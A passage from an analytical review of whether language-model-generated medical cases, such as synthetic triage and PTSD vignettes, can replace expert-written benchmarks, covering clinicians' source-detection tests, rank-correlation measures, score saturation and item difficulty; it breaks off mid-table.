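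In *Patient-Zero* (2025), Lai, Wang and colleagues had a model generate full patient records from medical reference works rather than from real records. Four physicians then made 112 blinded judgements about whether a human or a model had written a record. They called 60.7% of the synthetic records human-written, compared with 75.0% of the real ones. Lai and colleagues describe the difference as slight. If the judgements were split evenly between synthetic and real records, the physicians called 34 of 56 synthetic records and 42 of 56 real ones human-written. The 95% interval for the gap would then be about −3 to 31 percentage points, which is consistent with both no difference and a large one.

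Even that interval is probably too narrow. Lai and colleagues report very high agreement between the physicians (0.93, where 1 is perfect), which can only be measured on records that more than one of them judged. If all four judged the same records, there were only 28 records, and because the physicians nearly always agreed, each additional answer about a record added little information.

The third test, reported in *Can You Spot the Virtual Patient (VP)?* by Hosseinpourkhoshkbari, Muttreja and colleagues (2026), used conversations between a doctor and a patient instead of vignettes. Resident doctors played the patients in the human versions. In the others, GPT-4o answered the same questions from a summary of the patient's history. Fifty psychology undergraduates labelled ten conversations of each kind, and half of the students first received a written hint about how computers tend to write.

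The table compares the three studies by the gap defined earlier. The published counts for the student study cover 47 of the 50 participants.

| Study and judges | Synthetic material judged AI-written | Human or real material judged AI-written | Gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zuo and colleagues: medical students and residents | 23% | 10% | 13 |
| Lai and colleagues: physicians | 39% | 25% | 14 |
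| Hosseinpourkhoshkbari and colleagues: undergraduates, no hint | 32% | 22% | 10 |
| Hosseinpourkhoshkbari and colleagues: undergraduates, with hint | 52% | 15% | 36 |

All the gaps are in the same direction, and all but the last row's are modest. The first row understates the difference, because many participants who doubted an AI-generated case answered "uncertain" instead of "AI-generated". None of these studies used cases as short as those in Syn-STARTS. A 25-word card gives a judge less to go on than a full patient record, so triage cases may well be harder to tell apart, as much because of their length as because of the generator's skill.

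### The FORMA study and its missing comparison

The largest test of whether clinicians can identify a vignette's source is Oren and colleagues' study of PTSD vignettes. They recruited 100 licensed clinicians with experience of PTSD, about half of them nurses and the rest mostly psychologists, general practitioners and psychiatrists. Each clinician rated 17 or 18 vignettes without knowing which model or method had produced them, which gave 1,600 ratings. The clinicians judged 85% of the vignettes from the full method to be human-written, compared with 49% of those made without the graph of causes and 22% of those made from the patient's background alone.

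These differences are enormous, and they show that the instructions to a generator can matter more than the choice of generator. With only the patient's background to work from, OpenAI's gpt-5.4 produced vignettes that clinicians attributed to AI 45% of the time. With the full method, the figure was zero. A small open model, Qwen2.5-32B, went from 91% to 31%, so its best vignettes fooled clinicians more often than the plainly prompted ones from the much stronger model. (Each of these percentages comes from roughly 50 ratings. Zero out of 50 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 6%.)

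But a model had written every vignette in the study, so there is no rate for expert-written vignettes to compare with the 85%. If clinicians would also call 85% of expert-written vignettes human, the full method's vignettes are indistinguishable from them by this measure. If they would call 98% of them human, the gap is 13 points, about the same as in the teaching trial. Oren and colleagues warn against reading the figure as proof that 85% of the vignettes are indistinguishable from human writing. Including a few dozen expert-written vignettes would have settled the question.

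### Scores below chance, and the clue of tidiness

A doctor who guesses which case in each of 20 pairs is synthetic is as unlikely to get 5 or fewer right as to get 15 or more. Reversing every answer would turn a score of 5 into 15. A doctor who reliably scores below chance has therefore noticed a real difference but misinterpreted it, for example by taking the smoother case for the human one.

An average score can hide clinicians' ability to tell model-written cases from expert-written ones. Suppose one doctor thinks models write smoothly and labels 16 of 20 cases correctly, while another thinks models write clumsily and labels 4 of 20 correctly. Together they get 20 of 40, the score expected from guessing, although both can separate the two kinds of case well. Researchers should therefore look at each judge's score and test for scores below chance as well as above it.

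Hosseinpourkhoshkbari and colleagues also report below-chance accuracy, but it came from the students' preference for answering "human" rather than from misreading the evidence. Without the hint, students correctly labelled only 32% of the GPT-4o conversations, and the researchers took this as a sign that the virtual patients had passed the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person. The students also labelled 78% of the human conversations correctly, so their overall accuracy was 55%, slightly above chance. They answered "human" for 73% of all the conversations, and this preference alone pushes accuracy on the synthetic half below 50%.

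The effect of the hint shows how much the judges' expectations matter. The hint was that computers write more formally, avoid fillers such as "um", repeat themselves less, and sometimes give longer answers. With it, students' accuracy on the GPT-4o conversations rose from 32% to 52%, and they became no worse at recognising the human ones. The differences were already in the text, but many students had missed them or not known what they meant. A program could count some of them. Across the full set of conversations, for example, the human patients used 2,651 interjections such as "oh" and "hmm", compared with 2,126 for GPT-4o.

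The physicians in the *Patient-Zero* study seem to have followed nearly the opposite rule. According to Lai and colleagues, the physicians tended to attribute complete, orderly records to people and records with gaps and muddled formatting to AI. Real records often have such faults. One physician complained that a real record mentioned stopping a drug for three days without naming the drug. The physicians attributed a quarter of the real records to AI and rated the synthetic records as more complete, at 4.00 out of 5 compared with 3.15 for the real ones.

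The FORMA ratings fit the same pattern. On a three-point clarity scale, clinicians gave vignettes from the full method an average of 2.68 and those from plain prompting 1.58. The vignettes they found unclear were largely the ones they attributed to AI. When asked who wrote a vignette, some clinicians may have judged its quality instead, especially since they also rated the same text for clarity.

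So tidiness can make a text look human to one group of judges and artificial to another. A pass in a source test may mean that the texts are alike, or that the judges looked for the wrong signs. A stricter test would first train the judges with labelled examples and feedback after each practice answer. If they still scored about 50% on many new pairs, that would be much better evidence of realism.

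Language models cannot safely replace the clinicians as raters. Oren and colleagues had two clinical experts and three language models rate the clarity of 330 vignettes. The experts scored the full method higher than plain prompting, with averages of 2.89 and 2.30, but all three models scored plain prompting slightly higher.

### From a realistic case to a good test

It makes sense to want clinicians to find the cases realistic, because a score means little if the cases are absurd. For example, the Syn-STARTS checks could pass a case labelled green in which a man walks around with two broken thigh bones. A model would then lose a point for answering "red" because of the injury and gain one for answering "green" despite it. Almost any doctor would catch this case, so review by clinicians covers the part of a case that the automatic checks leave out. A set that many clinicians found bizarre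 would not be worth using.

A set of vignettes that seems normal to clinicians is not necessarily good, and asking them who wrote a case is a poor way to find out whether its answer is right. The description of the 75-year-old woman freed from debris reads naturally, and a doctor could easily take it for an expert-written case without noticing that it omits her circulation. A test of whether doctors can identify who wrote each case would be more useful if they also triaged each patient, which would take only a few extra seconds per case.

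The PTSD vignettes generated with plain prompting rarely passed as human-written, but they covered the diagnostic criteria almost as fully as the others.

Readers also judge only one or two texts at a time, while a model's score depends on the whole set. The doctors in the Syn-STARTS study saw at most 20 of the 2,000 synthetic cases. If 5% of the pool had a glaring fault, there would be a 36% chance that none of those 20 would have it (0.95 to the power of 20). Some faults, such as the narrower vocabulary of the synthetic sets, show up only when someone compares many cases.

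A synthetic test set could consist of 500 flawless descriptions of patients who are all triaged red because they breathe more than 30 times a minute. Doctors comparing these with expert-written cases two at a time would have no reason to object. A model that knew only the breathing-rate rule would score 100% on the set, but it could miss every patient who breathes at a normal rate and is red because of poor circulation.

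## Do models score alike, and in the same order, on both kinds of case?

The most direct way to test a synthetic set is to run the same models on it and on the expert-written set, then compare the scores. Hagiwara and colleagues did this with six models and reported a correlation of 0.92, which is their second reason for trusting the synthetic set. However, a correlation can be high even when the best models rank in a different order on the two sets.

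### Four measures of agreement

Call a model's accuracy on the expert-written set x and its accuracy on the synthetic set y. Pearson's correlation coefficient, r, measures how closely the pairs of scores follow a rising straight line:

r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) ÷ √(Σ(x − x̄)² × Σ(y − ȳ)²)

Here x̄ and ȳ are the average scores. The result is 1 if the scores lie exactly on a rising line, −1 if they lie exactly on a falling line, and 0 if they have no linear relation. The line's height and steepness don't affect the result. Each model adds the product of its two differences from the averages, so one very weak model can account for most of the total.

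Spearman's rank correlation, ρ, applies the same formula to the models' ranks instead of their scores. If no models tie, it simplifies to

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² ÷ (n(n² − 1))

where n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's ranks on the two sets.

Kendall's rank correlation, τ, takes the models two at a time and counts the pairs that the two sets put in opposite orders:

τ = 1 − 2 × (pairs in opposite orders ÷ all pairs)

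A τ of 0.6 therefore means that the sets disagree about one pair in five. A variant called τ-b adjusts for tied scores.

None of these three coefficients depends on whether the scores are equal. The simplest measure of absolute agreement is the mean absolute error, the average size of the difference between x and y. It is zero only if every model gets the same score on both sets.

Four invented models show how far the measures can diverge.

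| Model | Expert-written set | Synthetic set 1 | Synthetic set 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.90 |
| B | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.91 |
| C | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.92 |
| D | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.99 |

| Agreement with the expert-written set | Synthetic set 1 | Synthetic set 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Pearson's r | 0.99 | 0.55 |
| Spearman's ρ | 0.20 | 1.00 |
| Kendall's τ | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Mean absolute error | 0.02 | 0.32 |

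Every model's score on synthetic set 1 is within four points of its expert-written score, and r is almost perfect because A scores far below the rest on both sets. But set 1 reverses the order of B, C and D, so a hospital that used it to choose a model would pick B, the weakest of the three good ones. Synthetic set 2 has an r of only 0.55, but it ranks the models in the same order as the expert-written set, so the hospital would pick D, the best model.

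Researchers who want to substitute one test for another should therefore report several measures. *Benchmarking Face Recognition without Real Faces* (2026), a study of computer-generated photographs as test material, reports r, ρ and the mean absolute error, and says a synthetic set must at least keep the models in the same order. Medical researchers often measure absolute agreement with Bland–Altman analysis, which gives the average difference between two measurements and the range in which about 95% of the differences should fall. *MedMeta* (2026) uses it with Pearson's r to compare the marks that medical experts and language models gave to the same answers.

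### The six pairs of scores behind the 0.92

Hagiwara and colleagues gave each model the 54 adult cases in TRIAGE, then ten separate synthetic sets of 54 cases with the same number of each colour. The synthetic scores below are averages over the ten sets, with the standard deviation between sets. The models are those Kirch and colleagues tested, except that Claude Opus 4 replaces Claude 3 Opus, which was no longer available.

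| Model | Expert-written cases | Synthetic cases |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 0.29 | 0.21 ± 0.03 |
| Mixtral-8x22B | 0.64 | 0.86 ± 0.01 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.57 | 0.58 ± 0.05 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 0.66 | 0.92 ± 0.02 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.57 | 0.85 ± 0.03 |
| GPT-4 | 0.72 | 0.85 ± 0.02 |

The published correlation of 0.92 is easy to reproduce. The average scores are 0.575 and 0.712, the products of the models' distances from those averages add up to 0.190, and 0.190 ÷ √(0.114 × 0.373) is 0.92. Mistral-7B alone contributes 0.143 of the 0.190, or three quarters. Its scores of 0.29 and 0.21 are about what random guessing among the four colours would give. So most of the correlation comes from one model that can't do the task scoring far below the five that can on both sets.

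Hagiwara and colleagues don't give a confidence interval for r. The usual method is to convert r with Fisher's transformation,

z = ½ ln((1 + r) ÷ (1 − r))

which has a standard error of about 1 ÷ √(n − 3), and then convert the limits back. With six models, z is 1.62 and its standard error is 0.58, so the 95% interval for r runs from about 0.45 to 0.99. Even this is only a rough guide, because the method assumes that the scores follow a bell-shaped distribution, and five models in a cluster with one far below them don't look like that.

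Hagiwara and colleagues report the p-value as below 0.01 in their results and below 0.001 in their discussion. The scores in the table give about 0.008, so the first is right. Either value is evidence only that the true correlation is not zero. Models that differ this much would probably also show a significant correlation between two tests of almost any reading skill.

Here are all four measures, with and without Mistral-7B:

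| Measure | All six models | Without Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Pearson's r | 0.92 | 0.55 |
| Spearman's ρ | 0.72 | 0.50 |
| Kendall's τ-b | 0.64 | 0.44 |
| Mean absolute error | 0.16 | 0.18 |

Leaving out Mistral-7B checks how much the correlation depends on one model. The check is sound, but with only five models left, the interval for r runs from −0.64 to 0.96, which rules out very little. The rank correlations are unimpressive even with all six models, where ρ has to reach about 0.89 to be significant at the 5% level.

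The six models form 15 pairs, of which 11 are in the same order on both sets and two are reversed. The remaining two are ties, one in each set. Both reversals involve GPT-4, which ranks first on the expert-written cases but falls behind Claude Opus 4 and Mixtral-8x22B on the synthetic cases, where it ties with GPT-3.5. Someone who needed only the best model for triage would therefore choose Claude Opus 4 if they used the synthetic cases instead of the expert-written ones.

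Absolute agreement is poor. The scores differ by 16 points on average, mainly because four of the six models score much higher on the synthetic cases. The Bland–Altman range for the difference (synthetic minus expert-written) runs from about −15 to +42 points, so a model's synthetic score is a poor guide to what it would score on TRIAGE.

### How sure is the expert-written order?

Some of the disagreements may be due to the small size of TRIAGE, the expert-written set, rather than to the synthetic set. Each TRIAGE score has a standard error of between 6 and 7 points, and GPT-4 leads Claude Opus 4 by only 6 points, or about three cases.

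A comparison of two models can be more precise than their separate standard errors suggest, because both answered the same cases. If A and B are the two models' results on each of N cases, the standard error of the difference in accuracy is

√((Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B)) ÷ N)

When the models tend to fail on the same cases, the covariance is positive and the error shrinks. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends this paired comparison because it increases precision without new data. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) also recommends it.

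GPT-4's three-case lead over Claude Opus 4, however, is not significant even in a paired comparison, whatever the individual answers were. Only the cases that exactly one of the two models gets right can separate them. The most favourable pattern for GPT-4 would be three cases that it alone gets right and none that Claude Opus 4 alone gets right. If the models were equally good, all three would still favour the same model a quarter of the time (2 × 0.5³ = 0.25). Any other pattern that produces a lead of three is weaker evidence.

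By the same reasoning, a model must lead by at least six cases, or 11 points, on TRIAGE before its lead could be significant at the 5% level (2 × 0.5⁶ = 0.03). Only seven of the 15 pairs of models are that far apart: the five that include Mistral-7B, and GPT-4 paired with Claude 3 Haiku and with GPT-3.5. On the synthetic set, six of these seven pairs are in the same order and the other is tied. Both reversals are among the remaining eight pairs, where the gap on TRIAGE is too small to be significant.

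The synthetic order is much more certain because it is based on 540 cases, and Claude Opus 4 is seven points ahead of GPT-4, with a spread of only two points between sets for either model. Hagiwara and colleagues also tried synthetic sets of different sizes, with equal numbers of each colour. Going from 12 to 200 cases cut the standard deviation between sets from 0.129 to 0.023 for GPT-3.5 and from 0.053 to 0.017 for Claude Opus 4. This overall decline is as expected from the formula for sampling error. The standard deviation rose between 20 and 56 cases for GPT-4 and Mistral-7B, although they describe the decline as consistent. The rise is not surprising, since each standard deviation comes from only ten sets.

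This stability shows that synthetic sets from the same pool give similar results. They could still differ from the results on TRIAGE, because a bias in the pool would affect all ten sets alike.

Sampling error in the expert-written scores also lowers the correlation we should expect. Apart from Mistral-7B, the models' scores on TRIAGE have a standard deviation of about 6 points, which is no larger than the sampling error of one score. Part of that error doesn't affect the comparison, because a batch of hard cases lowers every model's score equally. But if sampling error made up half the variance in the five models' scores, even a flawless synthetic set would correlate with them at only about √0.5, or 0.71. The correlation of 0.55 is therefore weak evidence against the synthetic set, and the test was too small to show whether the two kinds of case rank good models alike.

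The expert-written set's agreement with itself is a better baseline than a perfect correlation. *BenchBrowser* (2026), a study of how to check what benchmarks measure, estimates this kind of agreement by drawing two random samples of the same size from the original benchmark, ranking the models on each, and calculating τ between the rankings. Hagiwara and colleagues could do something similar by resampling the 54 TRIAGE cases, since they have each model's answers. Even much larger tests don't agree perfectly. For software that makes predictions from tables, *STRABLE* (2026) estimates that two benchmarks of 54 datasets each (whole datasets, not single cases) would have a τ of about 0.86, with 7% of pairs in opposite orders.

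One discrepancy in the Syn-STARTS scores is hard to explain by small sample size. Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-3.5 both score 0.57 on TRIAGE, but GPT-3.5 scores 0.85 on the synthetic cases and Claude 3 Haiku only 0.58. If their TRIAGE results were independent, the 95% interval for the difference between them would be about ±19 points, which is smaller than the 27-point gap on the synthetic cases. This is the most striking of 15 pairs, so some of the discrepancy may still be due to chance. But it suggests that the synthetic cases test something that GPT-3.5 does well and Claude 3 Haiku does badly, and that TRIAGE tests it less. The discrepancy barely affects rank correlations because the two models tie on TRIAGE.

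### Larger tests outside medicine

Researchers in other fields have compared synthetic and human-written tests using more models and more questions. In *Grounding Generative Evaluations of Language Models in Unsupervised Document Corpora*, Majurski and Matuszek (2025) took 12 existing sets of human-written questions about particular texts, including one set on medical research. They drew 100 texts from each set and had language models write new questions about them. Each generator listed the topics in a text, then wrote one question and answer for each topic. They tried 13 generators separately and also mixed the questions from five of them into an "ensemble".

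When scores were averaged over the 12 sets, the ensemble's multiple-choice questions ranked the models much as the human-written questions did (ρ = 0.91). The coefficients imply 13 evaluated models, which gives ρ a 95% interval of roughly 0.70 to 0.97. Pearson's r was lower, at 0.74. It was calculated from each model's score on each set separately, so it didn't benefit from averaging and also depended on whether the new questions reproduced the differences in difficulty between sets.

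The choice of generator made a large difference:

| Generator | r, multiple choice | ρ, multiple choice | ρ, open-ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of five | 0.74 | 0.91 | 0.61 |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 0.82 | 0.92 | 0.68 |
| gpt-4.1 | 0.58 | 0.80 | 0.43 |
| gpt-4.1-mini | 0.28 | 0.75 | 0.46 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.54 | 0.25 | 0.42 |

The smallest Llama model produced a reasonable r but a nearly useless ranking, and gpt-4.1-mini did the reverse. Majurski and Matuszek say their findings are the same for multiple-choice and open-ended questions, but ρ was lower with open-ended questions for ten of the 13 generators, and the ensemble's ρ fell to 0.61.

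Many of the human-written questions made no sense without the text beside them, so Majurski and Matuszek had a language model, Llama-4-Maverick, reword them and write the wrong options for the multiple-choice versions. Llama-4-Maverick was also the best generator of multiple-choice questions, so some of the agreement between its questions and the human-written ones may have come from its own wording. They repeated the rewording with two other models and got nearly the same results, which makes this less of a worry.

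Majurski and Matuszek also tried a harder substitution. They generated questions from open textbooks to reproduce six subjects of MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of difficult exam questions, without matching the topics. Model rankings on the generated and original questions correlated with a ρ of 0.83, and scores with an r of 0.78. When they checked 120 of the generated questions by hand, nine were badly formed or had a wrong answer. They consider the method not yet suitable for the most capable models.

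Van Elburg, van der Putten and Marx (2025), in *Can we Evaluate RAGs with Synthetic Data?*, found a sharper limit. They studied retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software looks up relevant passages in a collection of documents and a language model answers from them. For each of four collections, two public and two belonging to a software company, they compared about 100 questions from people with 100 written by GPT-4o.

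In their first experiment, the researchers kept the answering model the same and changed only the retrieval settings. One system retrieved a single passage, one up to five, one up to ten, and one always took the ten best matches, however poor. The synthetic and human-written questions mostly ranked these four systems alike. The average τ ranged from 0.67 to 0.84 across the measures that compare an answer's wording or meaning with a reference answer. It was only 0.08 for one measure of the retrieved passages themselves, because a single passage was usually enough to answer a synthetic question but often not enough to answer a human-written one.

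In the second experiment, the retrieval settings stayed the same and the answering model varied among five candidates, including GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 Haiku. This time the two rankings were often largely unrelated, and some values of τ were negative, meaning the synthetic questions tended to reverse the order found with human-written questions.

Van Elburg and colleagues suggest two reasons. The synthetic questions were simpler and more specific than what real users ask, and models write in different styles, so a change in the kind of question can help one model and hurt another. GPT-4o may also have had an advantage on questions that it wrote. The numbers are small, and the researchers did no significance tests. Four systems form only six pairs, so one reversed pair lowers τ from 1 to 0.67. Still, the result matters for medical benchmarks because people usually want them for choosing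 between models, and that is where the synthetic questions failed.

*SHELF* (Bommarito, 2026) offers the most informative comparison because it has a human baseline. Bommarito generated nearly 63,000 documents to test software that sorts library material by subject. He ranked 24 embedding models, which turn text into numbers so that a computer can compare texts, on these synthetic documents and on two collections that people had written and catalogued.

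| Comparison | ρ | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic documents and book passages | 0.87 | 0.61 to 0.98 |
| Synthetic documents and catalogue records | 0.77 | 0.43 to 0.96 |
| Book passages and catalogue records | 0.96 | 0.86 to 0.99 |

The two human-written collections agree with each other more closely than either agrees with the synthetic one, although the intervals overlap and Bommarito doesn't claim a difference. Without the last row, 0.87 would look like about as much agreement as anyone could expect. A simple classifier that Bommarito trained on synthetic documents had an accuracy of 0.88 on synthetic documents but 0.32 on book passages.

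### Why wide gaps survive and narrow gaps may not

These results all make sense if a model's synthetic score is the sum of its expert-written score, a shift shared by all models, a shift specific to that model, and sampling error. If the synthetic cases are easier for every model by the same amount, the shared shift raises all the scores without changing their order. A model's own shift can change the order. For example, one model might apply numerical rules well but misread vague descriptions, while another might do the opposite. A synthetic set that always gives the breathing rate as a number will favour the first model.

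More cases reduce the sampling error but leave the models' own shifts as they were. Suppose the difference between two models' own shifts typically amounts to 10 points (its standard deviation), and the synthetic set is so large that sampling error no longer matters. The chance that the synthetic set puts the two models in the wrong order then depends on how far apart they really are:

| True gap on expert-written cases | Chance of the wrong order |
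|---|---|
| 2 points | 42% |
| 5 points | 31% |
| 10 points | 16% |
| 20 points | 2% |
| 40 points | less than 0.01% |

The 10-point figure is an assumption and may be too low for Syn-STARTS, given the 27-point gap between GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 Haiku. But with any realistic figure, a synthetic set will nearly always distinguish a very weak model from a good one and will often fail to distinguish between two good ones.

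This is also why the correlation depends so heavily on which models are included. Adding a few very weak models creates many pairs that are easy to rank, which raises ρ and τ. When Bommarito left out three weak models, the ρ between synthetic documents and catalogue records fell from 0.77 to 0.66, with an interval from 0.22 to 0.93. He also found that the ρ between two tasks on the synthetic documents rose from 0.45 for the first nine models to finish, all fairly small, to 0.82 for the full group of 24.

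The retrieval study fits too. Retrieving ten passages instead of one changes a system's answers considerably, usually for the better. The systems also shared an answering model, so they had the same style and probably similar shifts. Different answering models have different styles and may not differ much in average quality.

People choosing between models are mostly comparing ones with similar scores, since they have already ruled out the bad ones. In *Evaluation of multiple generative large language models on neurology board-style questions*, eight models answered 107 questions. ChatGPT-5 scored 84.1% and ChatGPT-4o scored 81.3%, a difference well within chance (p = 0.72), while the weakest model, an early version of Gemini, scored 39.3%. Any other sensible set of neurology questions would probably still put that Gemini model below the other two, but it could easily reverse the order of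 the top two, even if neurologists wrote every question.

The same thing happens on bigger leaderboards. *SALUS* (2026) finds that, on a well-known kind of test in which software turns questions into database queries, the leading system cannot be separated from any of the next 20 at the 95% level. It also shows that high agreement between rankings is not always reassuring. The rankings of the top 30 systems on the public and hidden parts of the test agreed more closely (τ = 0.66) than the error rate in the answer key should allow (0.41), probably because both parts contain the same kinds of wrong answer, which reward the same systems. A synthetic set that copied the quirks of an expert-written one could produce similar rankings for the same reason.

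### Medical tests with newer models

Most of the six models in the Syn-STARTS comparison were already old when Hagiwara and colleagues tested them, and all are well behind the models of late 2026. Repeating the comparison with current models would be more useful than any further analysis of those six pairs of scores.

Zheng, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *BenchBench*, come fairly close to testing this in medicine, with models from 2024 and 2025. They extracted the topics and terms from MedXpertQA, a benchmark of expert-level medical questions, and had six models each use them to write a set of about 300 new questions. Ten models then answered all the sets. They did the same for computer science, mathematics and reasoning about other people's thoughts. For each generated set, they calculated τ between its ranking of the ten models and a reference ranking.

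Zheng and colleagues report that the agreement "varies sharply by variant", meaning by subject, language and type of question. Rankings were less stable on questions that separated strong models from weak ones poorly. Their reference ranking could come from the original benchmark or from the pooled scores on the generated sets. If it came from the pooled scores, a high τ would show only that the generated sets agree with one another. So the study is good evidence that rankings can be unstable, but much weaker evidence that a stable ranking matches the one experts' questions would give.

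A check on PubHealthBench, one of the tests in Warner and colleagues' suite, has a similar limitation. Its developers generated the questions automatically and reviewed a small part of them by hand. Models' scores on the reviewed part correlated highly with their scores on the full set, which suggests that faulty questions didn't distort the scores much. But the reviewed questions were also generated automatically, so the result doesn't show how the models would do on an expert-written test.

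Expert-written medical tests don't always rank models in the same order either. *Measuring Competency, Not Performance* (2025) compares a ranking of medical models by accuracy with their rankings on other medical tasks. τ was 0.55 for health conversations, 0.34 for a test of writing clinical text, and −0.30 for summarising notes, with eight to 14 models in each comparison. A synthetic set that tests a different skill from the expert-written set is likely to rank models differently, however well it is made. Syn-STARTS has an advantage here because it uses the same task, prompt and four answers as TRIAGE.

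### What happens when scores approach 100%

Claude Opus 4 already scores 0.92 on the synthetic triage cases, so a better model can score at most 0.08 higher. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026) calls a benchmark saturated when its top models score near the maximum and the differences between them are not statistically significant. Saturation affects each measure of agreement differently.

If four models have true accuracies of 0.60, 0.70, 0.80 and 0.90 on expert-written cases, and a synthetic set is easy enough to cut every model's error rate to a tenth, their true accuracies on the synthetic set are 0.96, 0.97, 0.98 and 0.99. Plotted against the expert-written accuracies, these lie on a straight line and in the same order, so r, ρ and τ would all be 1 with unlimited cases. The mean absolute error would still be large, at 22.5 percentage points.

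With 54 synthetic cases, the correlation (r) falls to roughly 0.47 on average, even if the expert-written scores contain no error, because sampling error accounts for most of the variation in the synthetic scores. A one-point gap between two models is about half a case, so they will often tie or change places by luck. With 2,000 cases, r rises to about 0.95. A large pool can therefore make up for some compression, provided that the few remaining mistakes reflect the same weaknesses as mistakes on the expert-written cases.

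Tied scores reduce the number of pairs that Kendall's τ-b can use, so a few reversals have a large effect. If every model gets every synthetic case right, r, ρ and τ-b are undefined, because the formulas divide zero by zero.

Absolute agreement can be high even when neither set can help anyone choose a model. If the synthetic and expert-written sets are both too easy, every model will score close to 100% on both, and the mean absolute error will be tiny.

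In the study by Majurski and Matuszek, scores were compressed when gpt-4.1-mini wrote the questions. The questions were so easy that all the evaluated models scored close to 100%, and r fell to 0.28. The rank correlation was higher, at 0.75, probably because it used averages over all 12 sets of questions, and averaging over that many questions can still reveal small differences between models.

Researchers also need a different kind of error bar when scores are close to perfect. The usual standard error is zero for a model that gets all 54 cases right, as if its accuracy were certain. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) recommends alternatives for small test sets, such as the Wilson interval. For 54 correct answers out of 54, that interval runs from about 0.93 to 1, so the model could still have a true error rate of about one in 15.

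Mistakes in the answer key also matter more when comparing high-scoring models. A 1% error in the key would hardly matter if the models get half the cases wrong, but if they get nearly everything right, it could put a model that happens to make the same mistakes as the key ahead of one that applies START perfectly.

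## Are synthetic cases as hard as expert-written ones?

Synthetic test sets tend to be easier than the expert-written sets they imitate, which pushes scores towards 100% and makes good models harder to compare. The evidence comes from models that answered both kinds of question and from medical students and doctors who sat exams containing both.

### Item difficulty and item discrimination

Test designers describe each question, or item, by its difficulty (how often test-takers get it wrong) and its discrimination (how well it separates strong test-takers from weak ones). Discrimination here does not refer to telling synthetic cases from human-written ones.

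If 70 of 100 students answer a triage question correctly, its difficulty is 0.30, the share who got it wrong. Exam researchers usually report the 0.70 instead and often call it the "difficulty index", so a higher index means an easier question. All the exam results below are shares of correct answers.

To calculate discrimination, examiners rank the students by their total exam score and compare the top 27% with the bottom 27%:

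D = share correct in the top group − share correct in the bottom group

If 24 of the top 27 students and 12 of the bottom 27 get the triage question right, D is (24 − 12) ÷ 27, or 0.44. For a high-stakes medical exam, *AI versus human-generated multiple-choice questions for medical education* (Law, So and colleagues, 2025) counts a D of 0.30 or more as good and less than 0.20 as marginal or poor. A negative D means weak students did better than strong ones, which can be a sign of a wrong answer key. Some researchers instead correlate students' results on the question (0 or 1) with their total scores.

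Very easy items can't discriminate much. If 96 of the 100 students answer correctly and the other four are all in the bottom group, D is only 4 ÷ 27, or 0.15.

### The gap in the triage scores

The six models in the Syn-STARTS comparison averaged 0.58 accuracy on the expert-written cases and 0.71 on the synthetic ones. Both sets had the same number of cases of each triage colour, so the mix of colours can't explain the gap. Claude Opus 4 got 34% of the expert-written cases wrong but only 8% of the synthetic ones. That difference is about four standard errors, too large to be explained by the small size of TRIAGE, the expert-written set. Errors in TRIAGE's answer key may explain part of it.

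The synthetic cases were not easier for every model. GPT-3.5 scored 28 points higher on them than on TRIAGE, while Mistral-7B scored eight points lower. Claude 3 Haiku, which had tied with GPT-3.5 on TRIAGE, gained only one point. Subtracting the average gap from a model's synthetic score would therefore give a poor estimate of its score on expert-written cases.

The synthetic set also separated some of the models less well. GPT-3.5, Mixtral-8x22B and GPT-4 were up to 15 points apart on TRIAGE, but within a point of one another on the synthetic cases. Since the doctors in the study didn't triage the patients, the results don't show whether people would find the synthetic cases easier too.

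### Reading tests rewritten by a language model

Gill, Ravichander and Marasović (2025), in *What Has Been Lost with Synthetic Evaluation?*, tested the same kind of substitution more thoroughly, though not in medicine. They had GPT-4 Turbo write new versions of two sets of human-written questions about Wikipedia passages, to the same specification as the originals. The two sets were CondaQA, which tests whether a reader understands negation, and DROP, which tests reasoning about quantities, such as subtracting one number in a passage from another.

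Both sets include edits, small changes to the text that help show whether a model understood it or just guessed correctly. One CondaQA passage says that nearly all of a man's possessions were destroyed except a guitar and a car, and a question asks whether he could use his guitar after the fire. In the edited passage, the guitar is among the things destroyed, so the answer changes. Each CondaQA question comes with the original passage and three edited ones. The first rewords the negation, the second changes what it applies to, and the third removes it. A model passes the full bundle only if it answers correctly for all four passages.

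The instructions for human crowdworkers made poor prompts, so Gill and colleagues wrote new prompts that split the task into steps for GPT-4 Turbo. The model wrote eight questions for each passage, then filtered out unsuitable ones in further calls. One of the researchers checked samples by hand and found that 73% of the CondaQA questions and 89% of the DROP questions met the guidelines.

Gill and colleagues also asked 16 language-processing researchers to compare generated and human-written material, shown in random order. They judged whether each question or edit was valid and which of the two better met the guidelines. Some comparisons were ties.

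| Material | Generated: valid | Human-written: valid | Preferred generated | Preferred human-written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CondaQA questions | 65% | 58% | 36% | 32% |
| CondaQA edits: reworded negation | 77% | 65% | 32% | 19% |
| CondaQA edits: changed scope | 65% | 61% | 39% | 36% |
| CondaQA edits: negation removed | 84% | 90% | 20% | 19% |
| DROP questions | 81% | 78% | 25% | 19% |
| DROP edits: extra reasoning step | 78% | 84% | 19% | 34% |

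The reviewers preferred the generated version more often in five of the six rows, but each row covers only about 30 comparisons. For CondaQA, for example, they preferred the generated questions by 11 votes to 10. When Gill and colleagues left out the generated items that either the reviewer or the researcher had judged invalid, the generated versions were preferred in all six rows, mostly by wider margins. That comparison is less fair because they didn't remove invalid human-written items in the same way.

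Gill and colleagues then ran five models on both versions. Of the generated items, they used only those that one of the researchers had judged valid and for which at least two of three paid annotators agreed on the answer. The table shows the percentage of full CondaQA bundles each model passed and its score on DROP, which measures word overlap between the model's answer and the correct one.

| Model | CondaQA bundles, human-written | CondaQA bundles, generated | DROP, human-written | DROP, generated |
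|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 39.5 | 45.5 | 59.3 | 81.8 |
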